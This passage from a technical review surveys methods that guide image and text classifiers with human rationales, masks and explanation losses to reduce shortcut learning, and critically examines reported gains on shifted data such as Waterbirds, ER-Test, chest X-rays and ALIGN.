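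Even a separable cue can defeat the gradient penalty if the test is harder, as in the digit experiment by Heo and colleagues, who blamed the lack of control over gradients between the training points. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient in a whole neighbourhood of each point:

penalty = λ · max ‖ m ⊙ ∇f( x + m ⊙ ξ ) ‖

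Here m is 1 at irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, and the maximum runs over all changes ξ of length less than ε. If the gradient at the irrelevant features stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changing those features by a distance d within that neighbourhood can change the output by at most δ · d, a limit the original penalty does not give. With δ = 0.02, a change of 3 in the decoy square could change the output by at most 0.06.

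Ghitu and colleagues approximate this maximum with the same kinds of methods used in perturbation training. They report 20 percent fewer test errors than the best earlier methods across planted and natural shortcuts. Masks on 20 percent of the training examples were enough to mitigate the shortcuts effectively.

### Birds on the wrong background

Experiments on small grey pictures don't show whether the approach works on photographs, and pixel-perfect masks are laborious to draw. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used boxes around objects instead. Their preferred loss, the energy loss, is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. If 6 of 10 units of positive attribution are inside, the loss is −0.6. The loss doesn't depend on where in the box the attribution falls, so the network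 can ignore the background that a box usually includes. The alternative L1 loss compares the attribution map with the box pixel by pixel and pushes the network to spread attribution evenly across the box.

On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, drawing boxes on just 25 training images (1 percent) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, and the classification score fell by only 0.3 points. Boxes on 10 percent of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them, and enlarging the boxes by half barely affected the energy loss.

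The VOC test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so these results don't establish whether the network relied less on the background. In general, Rao and colleagues found that better maps came with some loss of accuracy on such data. Surroundings that help identify an object in training also help in the test, but guidance discourages the network from using them.

Rao and colleagues used the Waterbirds-100 dataset to test reliance on a planted shortcut. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both. The researchers supplied bounding boxes for 1 percent of the training images and guided three kinds of network. The table gives accuracy in percent with the energy loss for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a B-cos network, which is designed so that each pixel's contribution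 to the answer can be computed directly.

| Network and guided layer | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no guidance | 99.4 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, input | 99.2 | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, no guidance | 99.4 | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-50, input | 99.4 | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 99.5 | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |

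Guidance raised overall accuracy for every network in the table, but the networks still relied heavily on the background. The best one recognised 99.5 percent of landbirds on land but only 56.1 percent of landbirds on water, where guessing would score 50 percent. Guiding ResNet-50 at the input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues observed that the input maps of ordinary networks are noisy, which may make the maps hard to optimise.

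The researchers also reversed the task. They trained the network to classify the background instead of the bird, using a loss that rewarded attribution outside the box. For the B-cos network, accuracy rose from 80.1 to 83.6 percent overall and from 56.6 to 62.8 percent on waterbirds on land. The same pictures and loss could therefore strengthen either feature, depending on which region the researchers marked, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from the extra penalty.

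Rao and colleagues chose their settings using validation data with the same correlation between bird and background as the training data. A balanced validation set would have leaked information about the test that an engineer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have.

### Checking the suggested rule on new shapes

A model can stop using a planted cue without learning the rule the annotator intended. Tao and Shokri therefore built extra test sets in which only the intended rule gives the right answer. One of their tasks uses simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, all with the same rectangular body. The rationale is a small square over the tip of the triangle or part of the circle's arc. For the extra test, Tao and Shokri removed the bodies.

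They also changed how the rationale enters training. In a joint loss, the gradient that improves classification and the gradient that improves the map can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The whole network trains on the labels.
2. The network processes the full picture and a copy that shows only the marked region. A small layer between the feature detectors and the classifier learns to make the full picture's features resemble the copy's, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

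The planted cue in this task was a square in the top left corner for foxes and in the top right corner for cats. The table shows average accuracy in percent after training on 1,000 drawings. None of the whole-animal test drawings contained the cue.

| Training drawings | Test drawings | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted cue | Whole animals | 83.7 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
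| No planted cue | Heads only | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |
| Planted squares | Whole animals | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| Planted squares | Heads only | 55.8 | 61.8 | 69.3 |

Two-step training did best in every row. But without a planted cue, every method did about as well on heads alone as on whole animals, so the networks trained on labels had evidently learned something about head shape too, but less accurately. The extra test confirms that head shape drove the higher scores, but it doesn't show that the other networks followed a different rule.

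The rows with planted squares separate the methods better. The squares lowered accuracy on whole animals by 23.6 points for the label-only networks and 17.5 points for the two-step networks, so about three quarters of the loss remained. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the suggested evidence. Their photographs of two similar bird species, with a planted red or green square, are less informative about shortcuts because the squares hardly changed any method's accuracy.

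In another task, the networks classified triangles as pointing up or down. The extra test used a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle, which is a pentagon pointing the same way. After training on 100 triangles, accuracy on the pentagons was 67.3 percent with labels only, 60.5 percent with the gradient penalty and 85.5 percent with two-step training.

Rationales may save money when data is scarce. Training on 50 fox and cat drawings with rationales gave 75.0 percent, about the same as training on 500 drawings with labels alone. At the prices Tao and Shokri quote, 1.2 cents per label and 3.6 cents per rationale, annotating the 50 drawings would cost $2.40 and labeling the 500 would cost $6.00.

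### Clothing on photo backgrounds

These experiments used different networks, losses and cues, so we can't tell from them whether success depends on the training method or on the type of shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) varied both in one design. They took small grey pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten categories, resized and rotated each item, and pasted it at a random position on a colour photograph. This gave them an exact mask of the item to use as the rationale.

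They planted one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a type of background photograph, such as ships behind one category of clothing
- a colour cast over the whole picture, including the clothing

In training, the cue matched the correct category with probability p, set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One test set kept the training correlation, and the other used p = 0.1, which amounts to random assignment with ten categories. Each version had 20,000 training pictures, and there was also a clean version without a shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

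They tested the four objectives of VisFIS separately and together. The sufficiency objective uses pictures that show only the clothing, and the uncertainty objective uses pictures with the clothing hidden. The other two act on the attribution map, which here is the input gradient scaled to sum to one. Invariance penalises the share of the map outside the clothing, and alignment rewards similarity between the map and the mask. Because of the scaling, the network can't reduce either loss just by shrinking all its gradients.

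The shortcuts worked as intended. As p rose, networks trained on labels alone became more accurate on the test set with the same correlation and less accurate on the test set with random cues, especially with the square and the colour cast.

On random cues, sufficiency improved accuracy most clearly, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It helped most with the square and with strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four objectives sometimes did worse than sufficiency alone, although the researchers didn't tune the combination as a whole. The pattern was the same for the transformer, which had less to gain because it relied less on the shortcuts to begin with.

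No objective improved results notably on the clean pictures. If sufficiency worked only by supplying extra, more varied training pictures, it should have helped there too. A control with random masks would still have been useful, since they would often cover the coloured square as well.

The gains are also somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of λ for each objective and reported the one with the highest accuracy on random cues. An engineer who doesn't know the shortcut has no such test set for choosing λ. Picking the best of five results also tends to make an objective look helpful even if it has no real effect. This bias matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8.

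Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on the test set that kept the training correlation, which can happen when a correction succeeds. At p = 0.95, a network that used only the cue would score 95 percent on that test set and 10 percent on random cues. A network that ignored the cue and recognised 85 percent of the clothing would score 85 percent on both. An engineer who compared the two only on data like the training data would choose the network that used the cue.

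### Showing the network only the clothing or only the shortcut

To see which evidence each network used, Dembinsky and colleagues showed it the clothing and the shortcut separately. The foreground-only pictures contain the clothing on a plain background of average colour. The shortcut-only pictures contain just the coloured square, the photograph with the clothing covered, or a plain picture with the colour cast. In these pictures the cue always matches the category, so a network that had fully learned the shortcut could score 100 percent. The measure of interest is the difference:

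foreground preference = accuracy on foreground-only pictures − accuracy on shortcut-only pictures

If a network gets 60 percent of the foreground-only pictures right and 90 percent of the shortcut-only ones, its preference is −30 points, which means it relies more on the shortcut. This difference can rise even if the network gets worse at recognising clothing, as long as it loses more accuracy on the shortcut. The researchers therefore also examined the two accuracies separately and found, for example, that uncertainty training sometimes lowered both.

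Without guidance, the ResNet18 relied mainly on the coloured square at all three correlation strengths, even when the square matched the correct label only half the time. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mostly on the clothing at p = 0.5 and more on the shortcut as p rose to 0.95. Sufficiency training most reliably shifted the model's reliance towards the clothing, in the same settings where this training had raised accuracy. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less consistent effects.

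Sufficiency's advantage on this measure comes partly from training on pictures of clothing on a plain background, the same kind that the foreground-only test uses. The other networks were not trained on such pictures. Sufficiency's higher accuracy on complete pictures with random cues is better evidence that it changed what the network relies on.

### Why colour casts resist correction

None of the objectives reliably stopped the network from using the colour cast. If every shirt in the training data has a reddish tint, sufficiency training hides the background but leaves the tint, so the network can still classify the shirt correctly from its colour. Invariance and alignment move the attribution map onto the shirt, but those pixels contain the tint as well as the shape. A network that uses only the tint can therefore have a map that matches the mask perfectly.

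The coloured digits of Rieger and colleagues posed the same problem. A mask can show where the evidence is, but not which property of the marked pixels matters. In both experiments an engineer could eliminate the cue by removing colour from the pictures, but only after identifying colour as the shortcut. Sufficiency's lead over invariance and alignment was smaller on colour casts than on the other shortcuts, mainly because sufficiency gained less there.

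### Better maps and lower fidelity

Dembinsky and colleagues found that the objectives ranked in the opposite order when judged by their effect on the attribution maps rather than on the networks' behaviour. Invariance and alignment raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly.

The improvement also depended on the type of map. The researchers had guided plain input gradients, and the gains carried over well to two related methods. One averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and the other adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one. The gains were weaker for three methods that hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes. Similarly, Ferreira and colleagues found that guiding a text model's attention in the top layer barely changed more faithful maps.

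Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity, with a deletion test. They replaced a picture's pixels with the average colour in steps of 5 percent, once starting from the pixels that the map ranks highest and once from those it ranks lowest. After each step they recorded whether the network still gave its original answer:

fidelity = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Lᵢ is 1 if the model's answer stays the same after i steps of deleting the lowest-ranked pixels, and 0 otherwise. Mᵢ is defined the same way for the highest-ranked pixels, and n is the number of steps. A faithful map gives a high score, because deleting its top pixels soon changes the answer while deleting its bottom pixels doesn't. Early deletions matter most. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth 0.17.

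Fidelity did not consistently rise with accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and alignment raised fidelity in some settings, mostly for gradient maps, while sufficiency often lowered it for the ResNet18. With backgrounds at p = 0.95, for example, sufficiency made the network more accurate on random cues and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six kinds of map.

The combined objective had a similar result with the coloured square at p = 0.95. Accuracy on random cues rose, the network did better with only the clothing and worse with only the square, and the maps moved to the clothing. The correction worked by these measures, but fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the maps towards the clothing more than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps understated how sensitive the network still was to the square. An unguided network's maps can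 score higher on fidelity because they highlight the square and the network depends on it.

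## Tests on data from new sources

When researchers plant a shortcut, they know which cue to change, so they can measure directly how much a model relies on it. But when a classifier trained on film reviews is tested on restaurant reviews, they don't know in advance which of its cues will fail, so they can only compare its accuracy with that of a model trained without rationales.

This comparison needs several training runs per method, because chance affects results on new sources far more than results on familiar data. In an experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the accuracy of models trained the ordinary way had a standard deviation across random seeds of 0.8 points on familiar text and 6.8 points on one of the new sources. A five-point gain on that source from a single run would be weak evidence that a method is better.

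### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test

Joshi and colleagues designed ER-Test to compare explanation losses on three kinds of new data:

- Unseen datasets pose the same task with text from another source.
- Contrast sets contain small edits to test examples, such as changing "one dog" to "three dogs". A model gets credit only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly.
- Functional tests use sentences made from templates, each of which checks one ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

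They trained BigBird, a transformer for long texts, on short sentences from film reviews and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained on e-SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs, and tested on MNLI, which covers many kinds of writing and speech. They combined three maps (attention, input × gradient and a trained explainer) with six losses and ran each of the 18 combinations with three seeds. The table gives accuracy in percent, or the F1 score for MNLI, with standard deviations across seeds.

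| Training | Familiar sentences | Amazon | Yelp | Full-length film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |
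| Trained explainer, absolute error | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 92.1 ± 1.6 | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 44.2 ± 0.9 |

On familiar sentences, all 18 combinations scored within about 0.7 points of ordinary training. On the new reviews, all six versions that guided attention averaged higher than ordinary training on every collection. These six results are not independent because they share the same three baseline runs, and one bad baseline run would make all six look better. The trained explainer scored below ordinary training on Amazon with every loss.

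Joshi and colleagues describe the gains from input × gradient with absolute error as statistically significant, but their published averages and standard deviations don't support this. Their test, Welch's t-test, gives one-sided p-values of about 0.12 to 0.15 on the three review collections and 0.08 on MNLI, above their threshold of 0.05. The evidence is better for input × gradient with squared error on MNLI, where it scored 54.2 ± 2.7 (p ≈ 0.03).

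The ranking of the losses is also uncertain. Absolute error did best overall on reviews, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that it is strict enough to teach the model something but still lets marked words differ in importance. But with their settings, the Huber loss is exactly half the squared error, so replacing squared error with it has the same effect as halving λ. Yet the trained explainer reached 82.3 percent on Yelp with squared error and 89.9 percent with the Huber loss. A gap of several points between two losses may therefore have little to do with their form.

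Results on the contrast sets again differed between tasks. Guiding input × gradient with absolute error raised the share of sets the model answered entirely correctly from 73.9 to 81.5 percent for film reviews, but only from 16.8 to 17.5 percent for inference. In the functional tests, guiding input × gradient lowered the average failure rate on both tasks, guiding attention had mixed effects, and using the trained explainer led to more failures than ordinary training.

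People may not need to mark individual sentences to get the gains on reviews. Joshi and colleagues also used general lists of positive and negative terms to mark words automatically. With these labels, input × gradient with absolute error reached 92.0 percent on Amazon, 94.1 on Yelp and 95.8 on full-length film reviews, about the same as with human rationales. The lists still encode human judgments about which words express an opinion, but nobody has to read the training data. They worked less well in the functional tests, where only one of six versions beat ordinary training.

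### Rationales compared with more labels

An engineer with a fixed budget could pay for more labelled examples instead of rationales. To compare the two, Joshi and colleagues timed crowdworkers on 200 sentences. On average, workers took 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to highlight the evidence for a label they were given, and 263 seconds to do both. They then started from 1,000 labelled sentences and estimated what each kind of annotation would add for a given amount of time. Thirty minutes is enough for 13 new labels or 16 rationales, and 24 hours is enough for 615 labels or 783 rationales.

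They found that, on average, 30 minutes of highlighting improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labelling. This is surprising with only 16 rationales among 1,000 training sentences, but the contrast sets suggest a less impressive interpretation. The two methods performed about equally there because neither had helped. The model answered 71.8 percent of the sets entirely correctly with no extra annotation, 72.2 percent after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6 percent after 24 hours of labelling.

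With 48 hours, labelling raised that share to 77.1 percent, and labelling with highlighting raised it to 78.7 percent. Highlighting alone raised it to 73.4 percent and could not have raised it much more, because annotators would finish all 1,000 sentences in about 31 hours. Joshi and colleagues conclude that rationales suit small budgets and labels suit large ones, though the evidence is stronger for the claim about large budgets.

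More rationales also did not steadily improve accuracy. On full-length film reviews, accuracy was 92.4 percent when a random 5 percent of the training examples had rationales, 86.2 percent when a random 15 percent did, 89.8 percent when a random half did, and 95.5 percent when all did. When rationales were given for the examples on which an ordinary model's map was least concentrated, accuracy was 96.5 percent with 5 percent of the data and 93.5 percent with half.

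### Film-review rationales on products, restaurants and tweets

Larger gains come from methods that select words instead of guiding a map. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, trained on 1,200 of the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. They tested tagging, in which one network predicts both the label and the marked words, and selection, in which a classifier sees only the words that an extractor trained on rationales picks. They used two pre-trained models, BERT and ELECTRA, with five seeds each.

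| Model and training | Familiar film reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 85.9 ± 0.7 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 86.8 ± 1.7 | 70.6 ± 5.7 |
| BERT, tagging | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 83.5 ± 3.1 | 85.7 ± 1.6 | 73.2 ± 2.6 |
| BERT, selection | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 92.3 ± 1.2 | 91.6 ± 0.1 | 68.6 ± 2.2 |
| ELECTRA, labels only | 93.2 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 2.0 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 67.5 ± 4.5 |
| ELECTRA, tagging | 91.8 ± 1.4 | 75.5 ± 2.1 | 84.6 ± 1.8 | 72.5 ± 1.8 |
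| ELECTRA, selection | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 84.2 ± 1.6 | 94.7 ± 0.2 | 66.7 ± 3.0 |

Selection raised ELECTRA's accuracy on Yelp by 15.7 points, far more than the variation between seeds, but did not change its accuracy on familiar reviews. Tests on familiar reviews alone would therefore have shown no benefit from the rationales. On tweets, however, selection did slightly worse than ordinary training. Katakkar and colleagues did not try random highlights, so part of the gain on Yelp may come from classifying a short extract instead of a long review.

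Rationales for a quarter of the reviews were about as useful for tagging as a full set. Katakkar and colleagues write that both models gained about 6 percent on Amazon and on Yelp when trained with this smaller set. Their table shows this in three of the four cases, but BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose only from 86.8 to 86.9 percent.

Rationales raised the accuracy of Zaidan and colleagues' older approach, a support vector machine with contrast examples, from 55.7 to 74.8 percent on Yelp and from 50.9 to 68.7 percent on Amazon. Without rationales, it did little better than guessing on these sources, although it reached 75.2 percent on reviews from the source it was trained on.

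In natural language inference, by contrast, tagging lowered ELECTRA's F1 score on the two parts of MNLI from 86.5 to 81.9 and from 86.6 to 82.1, and selection lowered it further. With tagging, BERT's scores changed by less than the variation between seeds.

Katakkar and colleagues looked for the reason in the rationales. Annotators had marked 21 percent of the film reviews' vocabulary at least once, but 80 percent of the inference examples' vocabulary. A word like "horrible" counts against a film in almost any review, while "dog" may support either answer in an inference example. Training on the inference rationales may even teach a model the shortcut of treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. In pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first, the marked words of the two sentences overlap more than the full sentences do (0.30 against 0.25, as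 a share of all their distinct words). In contradictions, the marked words overlap less than the full sentences do (0.09 against 0.16).

The same argument about vocabulary explains the review results less well. About 78 percent of the words marked in the film reviews also occur in the Yelp data, but only 46 percent occur in the Amazon data. Fewer than half of those found in the Amazon data are associated with the same label there. Yet selection raised both models' accuracy on Amazon by more than 11 points.

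These losses on MNLI conflict with the gains that Joshi and colleagues found, and with those that Stacey and colleagues found by guiding attention. Katakkar and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the difference. The baselines also differ. Joshi and colleagues' ordinary model scored only 76.2 on e-SNLI itself and 46.2 on MNLI, so it had much more room to improve than ELECTRA. However, the two studies' MNLI scores are not directly comparable, because Katakkar and colleagues used only two of the three possible answers.

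*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) also reports better accuracy on both familiar and new data for a model that selects words. Its training rewards agreement with human highlights, answers that the selected words can support, and lower confidence when those words are missing. Because the training combines all three, the overall improvement cannot be credited to the human highlights alone.

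### Hate speech: accuracy, agreement and fairness

Hate speech detection is difficult to test on data from new sources because annotators of different datasets disagree about what counts as hate, so a drop in accuracy might come from the labels instead of the model. Katakkar and colleagues left it out for this reason. It otherwise seems a natural application, because a classifier that reacts to any mention of a minority group is relying on a shortcut.

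Eilertsen and colleagues trained attention-supervised classifiers on 20,148 English posts and, separately, on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments. Each model's test posts came from the same collection as its training posts, so the study shows that the method works in two languages but doesn't test whether a trained model transfers to new data. The table compares their models with the same models trained without attention supervision. Agreement is the overlap score between attention and human rationales. The fairness score measures how well the model separates hateful or offensive posts from normal ones when both mention a particular social group, and a perfect score is 1.

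| Language and λ | Accuracy | Agreement | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0 | 0.684 | 0.019 | 0.72 |
| English, 10 | 0.695 | 0.537 | 0.71 |
| English, 100 | 0.700 | 0.572 | 0.72 |
| Portuguese, 0 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.90 |
| Portuguese, 10 | 0.904 | 0.691 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese, 100 | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.85 |

In both Portuguese and English, agreement rose greatly while accuracy hardly changed. The English accuracy at λ = 10 has a standard deviation of 0.007 across five seeds, and accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend between λ = 0 and λ = 100. Even the gain in agreement depends on the measure. When Eilertsen and colleagues scored how well attention ranks all the words instead of checking only the top ones, their English model reached 0.753, below the 0.778 published for an ordinary BERT.

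Fairness stayed level in English and fell in Portuguese as λ rose. Eilertsen and colleagues call the Portuguese results stable, but the subgroup figures they cite are for English. They also highlight a second fairness measure, on which a low score means that the model misses hateful posts about a group. Their supervised English model scored 0.835, compared with 0.763 for an earlier attention-supervised BERT. But their model without supervision scored 0.817, so most of that advantage did not come from the rationales.

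They also asked two researchers to review the 597 English test posts that the model got wrong. The reviewers judged 335 of the original labels to be problematic, and removing these posts raised the F1 score from 0.682 to 0.796. Some of the labels were probably wrong, but removing only posts that a model got wrong would raise any model's score. A fair check would also review the posts the model got right.

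### Chest X-rays with expert masks

Hospitals use different scanners and treat different patients, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Researchers have often inferred this problem from attribution maps that highlight a patient's shoulder instead of the heart or lungs. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether correcting such maps is associated with better diagnosis on new data.

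The tests used real scans with controlled sampling, so the shift is only partly natural. For enlarged hearts, the scans came from two collections. In training, 90 percent of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test 90 percent came from the other. The pneumonia test used the same split between two X-ray views, one taken from the front and one from the back. Experts had drawn boxes around the affected regions in the pneumonia scans. The heart scans had only a circular mask that excluded the edges of the picture, where the two collections differed.

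Viviano and colleagues compared five ways to use the masks, with ten seeds each:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training picture.
- ActDiff trains on the full picture but adds the penalty λ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where x′ is the picture with its outside pixels shuffled and h is the network's internal vector. The penalty is zero when shuffling those pixels makes no difference to that vector.
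- Adversarial training has a similar aim. A second network tries to tell the two vectors apart, and the classifier learns to prevent it.
- GradMask penalises the gradients outside the mask of the difference between the two class scores.
- The gradient penalty is the one Ross and colleagues introduced.

The table shows AUC and overlap. AUC is the chance that a sick patient's scan gets a higher score than a healthy patient's. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and an equally large region of highest attribution, divided by their combined area. The attribution map comes from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path.

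| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |

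The ordinary pneumonia network did much worse than guessing because it had learned to recognise the view, which was now associated with the wrong answer. ActDiff raised its AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, the largest improvement on the X-rays, but the overlap with the experts' boxes fell. GradMask improved the overlap slightly but only brought the network up to the level of guessing. On the heart scans, masked training had the highest AUC but far less overlap than ActDiff or GradMask.

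Viviano and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial pictures with a planted cue in one corner, where networks with better maps generalised better. This relationship disappeared on the X-rays. They suggest that a filter a network learns from inside the mask can also respond to similar patterns outside it, so the map highlights outside regions even though the network learned nothing from them in training. The X-ray view also changes how the lungs themselves look, so a mask cannot remove this cue, as with the colour casts.

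The masks helped only when the correlation changed. When the researchers sampled sick and healthy patients equally from both views, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76 for pneumonia and ActDiff only 0.60. For the heart task, the AUCs were 0.93 and 0.63. Using ActDiff as a precaution would therefore have greatly reduced accuracy if the new hospital was similar to the old one.

The gains are somewhat optimistic, as in the clothing experiments, because Viviano and colleagues chose λ and the stopping point using validation scans with the same reversed correlation as the test scans. They caution that their samples were small and the shifts severe, so the relationship between maps and accuracy may be stronger elsewhere.

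### Masks that the model learns

Expert masks are expensive, and Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, replaced them with masks from a second network. Their method, ALIGN, trains a classifier and a small network called a masker in turn. For a picture x with correct label y, the masker outputs a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Its main loss is:

masker loss = ( f_y(x ⊙ M) − f_y(x ⊙ (1 − M)) − 1 )²

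Here f_y is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of 1 from the masked-in region and 0 from the rest of the picture. Two other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier then trains on the labels and on an explanation loss that pulls its Grad-CAM map towards M. It is also trained to give consistent maps for blends of two pictures, an idea from Li and colleagues.

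The main test uses VLCS, a set of about 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object, taken from four collections. Hong, Chen and colleagues trained on each collection in turn and tested on each of the other three, which gives 12 combinations. In the example they highlight, training on LabelMe and testing on Caltech101, ALIGN reached 96.63 percent, compared with 91.92 percent for the best competing method and 90.04 percent for ordinary training.

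ALIGN's lead over its best competitor was largest in that example. ALIGN was the most accurate method in 8 of the 12 combinations and did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Its accuracy averaged 65.9 percent over all 12, against 64.6 for ordinary training. When trained on LabelMe, it gained 6.0 points on average, but it lost 2.9 points when trained on SUN09, another of the collections.

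The appendix covers a second benchmark, animal photographs from four camera locations. ALIGN was the most accurate method in only 1 of 12 combinations. Its accuracy averaged 31.8 percent, compared with 31.1 for ordinary training and 34.5 for the best competitor. It did better on AUC, leading in 6 combinations. Hong, Chen and colleagues do not report how much results varied across seeds for either benchmark, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

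ALIGN's masker learns only from the labels and the classifier's own confidence, not from human judgments of relevance, so it can reproduce the classifier's shortcuts. Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 when it is shown only the grass and 0.3 when it is shown only the cow. A mask over the grass has a loss of (0.9 − 0.3 − 1)² = 0.16, while a mask over the cow has a loss of (0.3 − 0.9 − 1)² = 2.56. The masker would mark the grass, and the explanation loss would then train the classifier to concentrate on it. The preference for small masks could favour the cow, but only because the cow covers less of the picture.

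People took part in the study only afterwards, when four volunteers compared the learned masks with those of SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. In the results the researchers highlight, the volunteers preferred the learned masks 149 times and SAM's 115 times. This preference is modest, and it does not show whether either mask matches what a person would have marked.

Hong, Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers with other masks and tested them on data from the same sources as the training data. On one collection, using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90 percent accuracy, almost the same as ALIGN's 86.91. On all four VLCS collections, training with SAM's masks gave lower accuracy than training without an explanation loss. The researchers did not repeat this comparison on new sources, so it is unknown how much the learned masks contributed to the gains there.

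### How large the gains are

The studies' headline results are much larger than the averages. The table gives the change in percentage points relative to ordinary training, averaged over each study's new sources. Katakkar and colleagues used five sources: short film-review sentences, rewritten reviews, data from Amazon, data from Yelp, and tweets.

| Method | New data | Average change | Largest gain |
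|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, input × gradient with absolute error | 3 review collections | +3.2 | +5.7 |
| Joshi and colleagues, all 18 combinations | 3 review collections | +0.2 | +6.8 |
| Katakkar and colleagues, BERT with tagging | 5 sentiment collections | +2.2 | +5.4 |
| Katakkar and colleagues, ELECTRA with selection | 5 sentiment collections | +6.0 | +15.7 |
| Katakkar and colleagues, ELECTRA with tagging | 2 parts of MNLI | −4.6 | none |
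| ALIGN | 12 pairs of photo collections | +1.3 | +6.6 |
| ALIGN | 12 pairs of camera locations | +0.7 | +24.3 |

For sentiment, it is reasonable to expect a gain of about 2 to 6 points if the method suits the task, though attention losses gained less in some experiments. Ferreira and colleagues found a gain of 0.9 points. Gains are most likely when the marked words keep their meaning in the new source and the ordinary model does badly there or varies a lot between seeds. On the X-rays, gains also required a strong correlation that reversed between training and test.

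The second row of the table shows that the explanation losses in ER-Test made almost no difference on new reviews when averaged over all 18 combinations. A paper that reported only the best combination could have claimed a gain of nearly 7 points. Joshi and colleagues published all 18 results. They used familiar data to choose the combination for their later experiments, which an engineer without access to the new source could also have done.

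## Controls with random and irrelevant annotations

The gains on new sources are measured by comparing a model trained with human rationales to the same model trained on labels alone. Training with rationales also adds a second term to the loss, which can help by itself. A large network can memorise its training examples, including accidental details that will not recur. The extra term pulls the parameters away from the values that fit those examples best, so it can reduce overfitting whether or not its targets make sense.

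A control model trained with the same loss on random annotations separates the effect of the penalty from that of the human judgments. The control's improvement over the unguided model measures the penalty's effect, and the guided model's improvement over the control measures the effect of the human judgments. Some researchers invert the human marks, so that the model has to focus on what people considered irrelevant. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, instead shuffled gaze maps so that they no longer matched the images.

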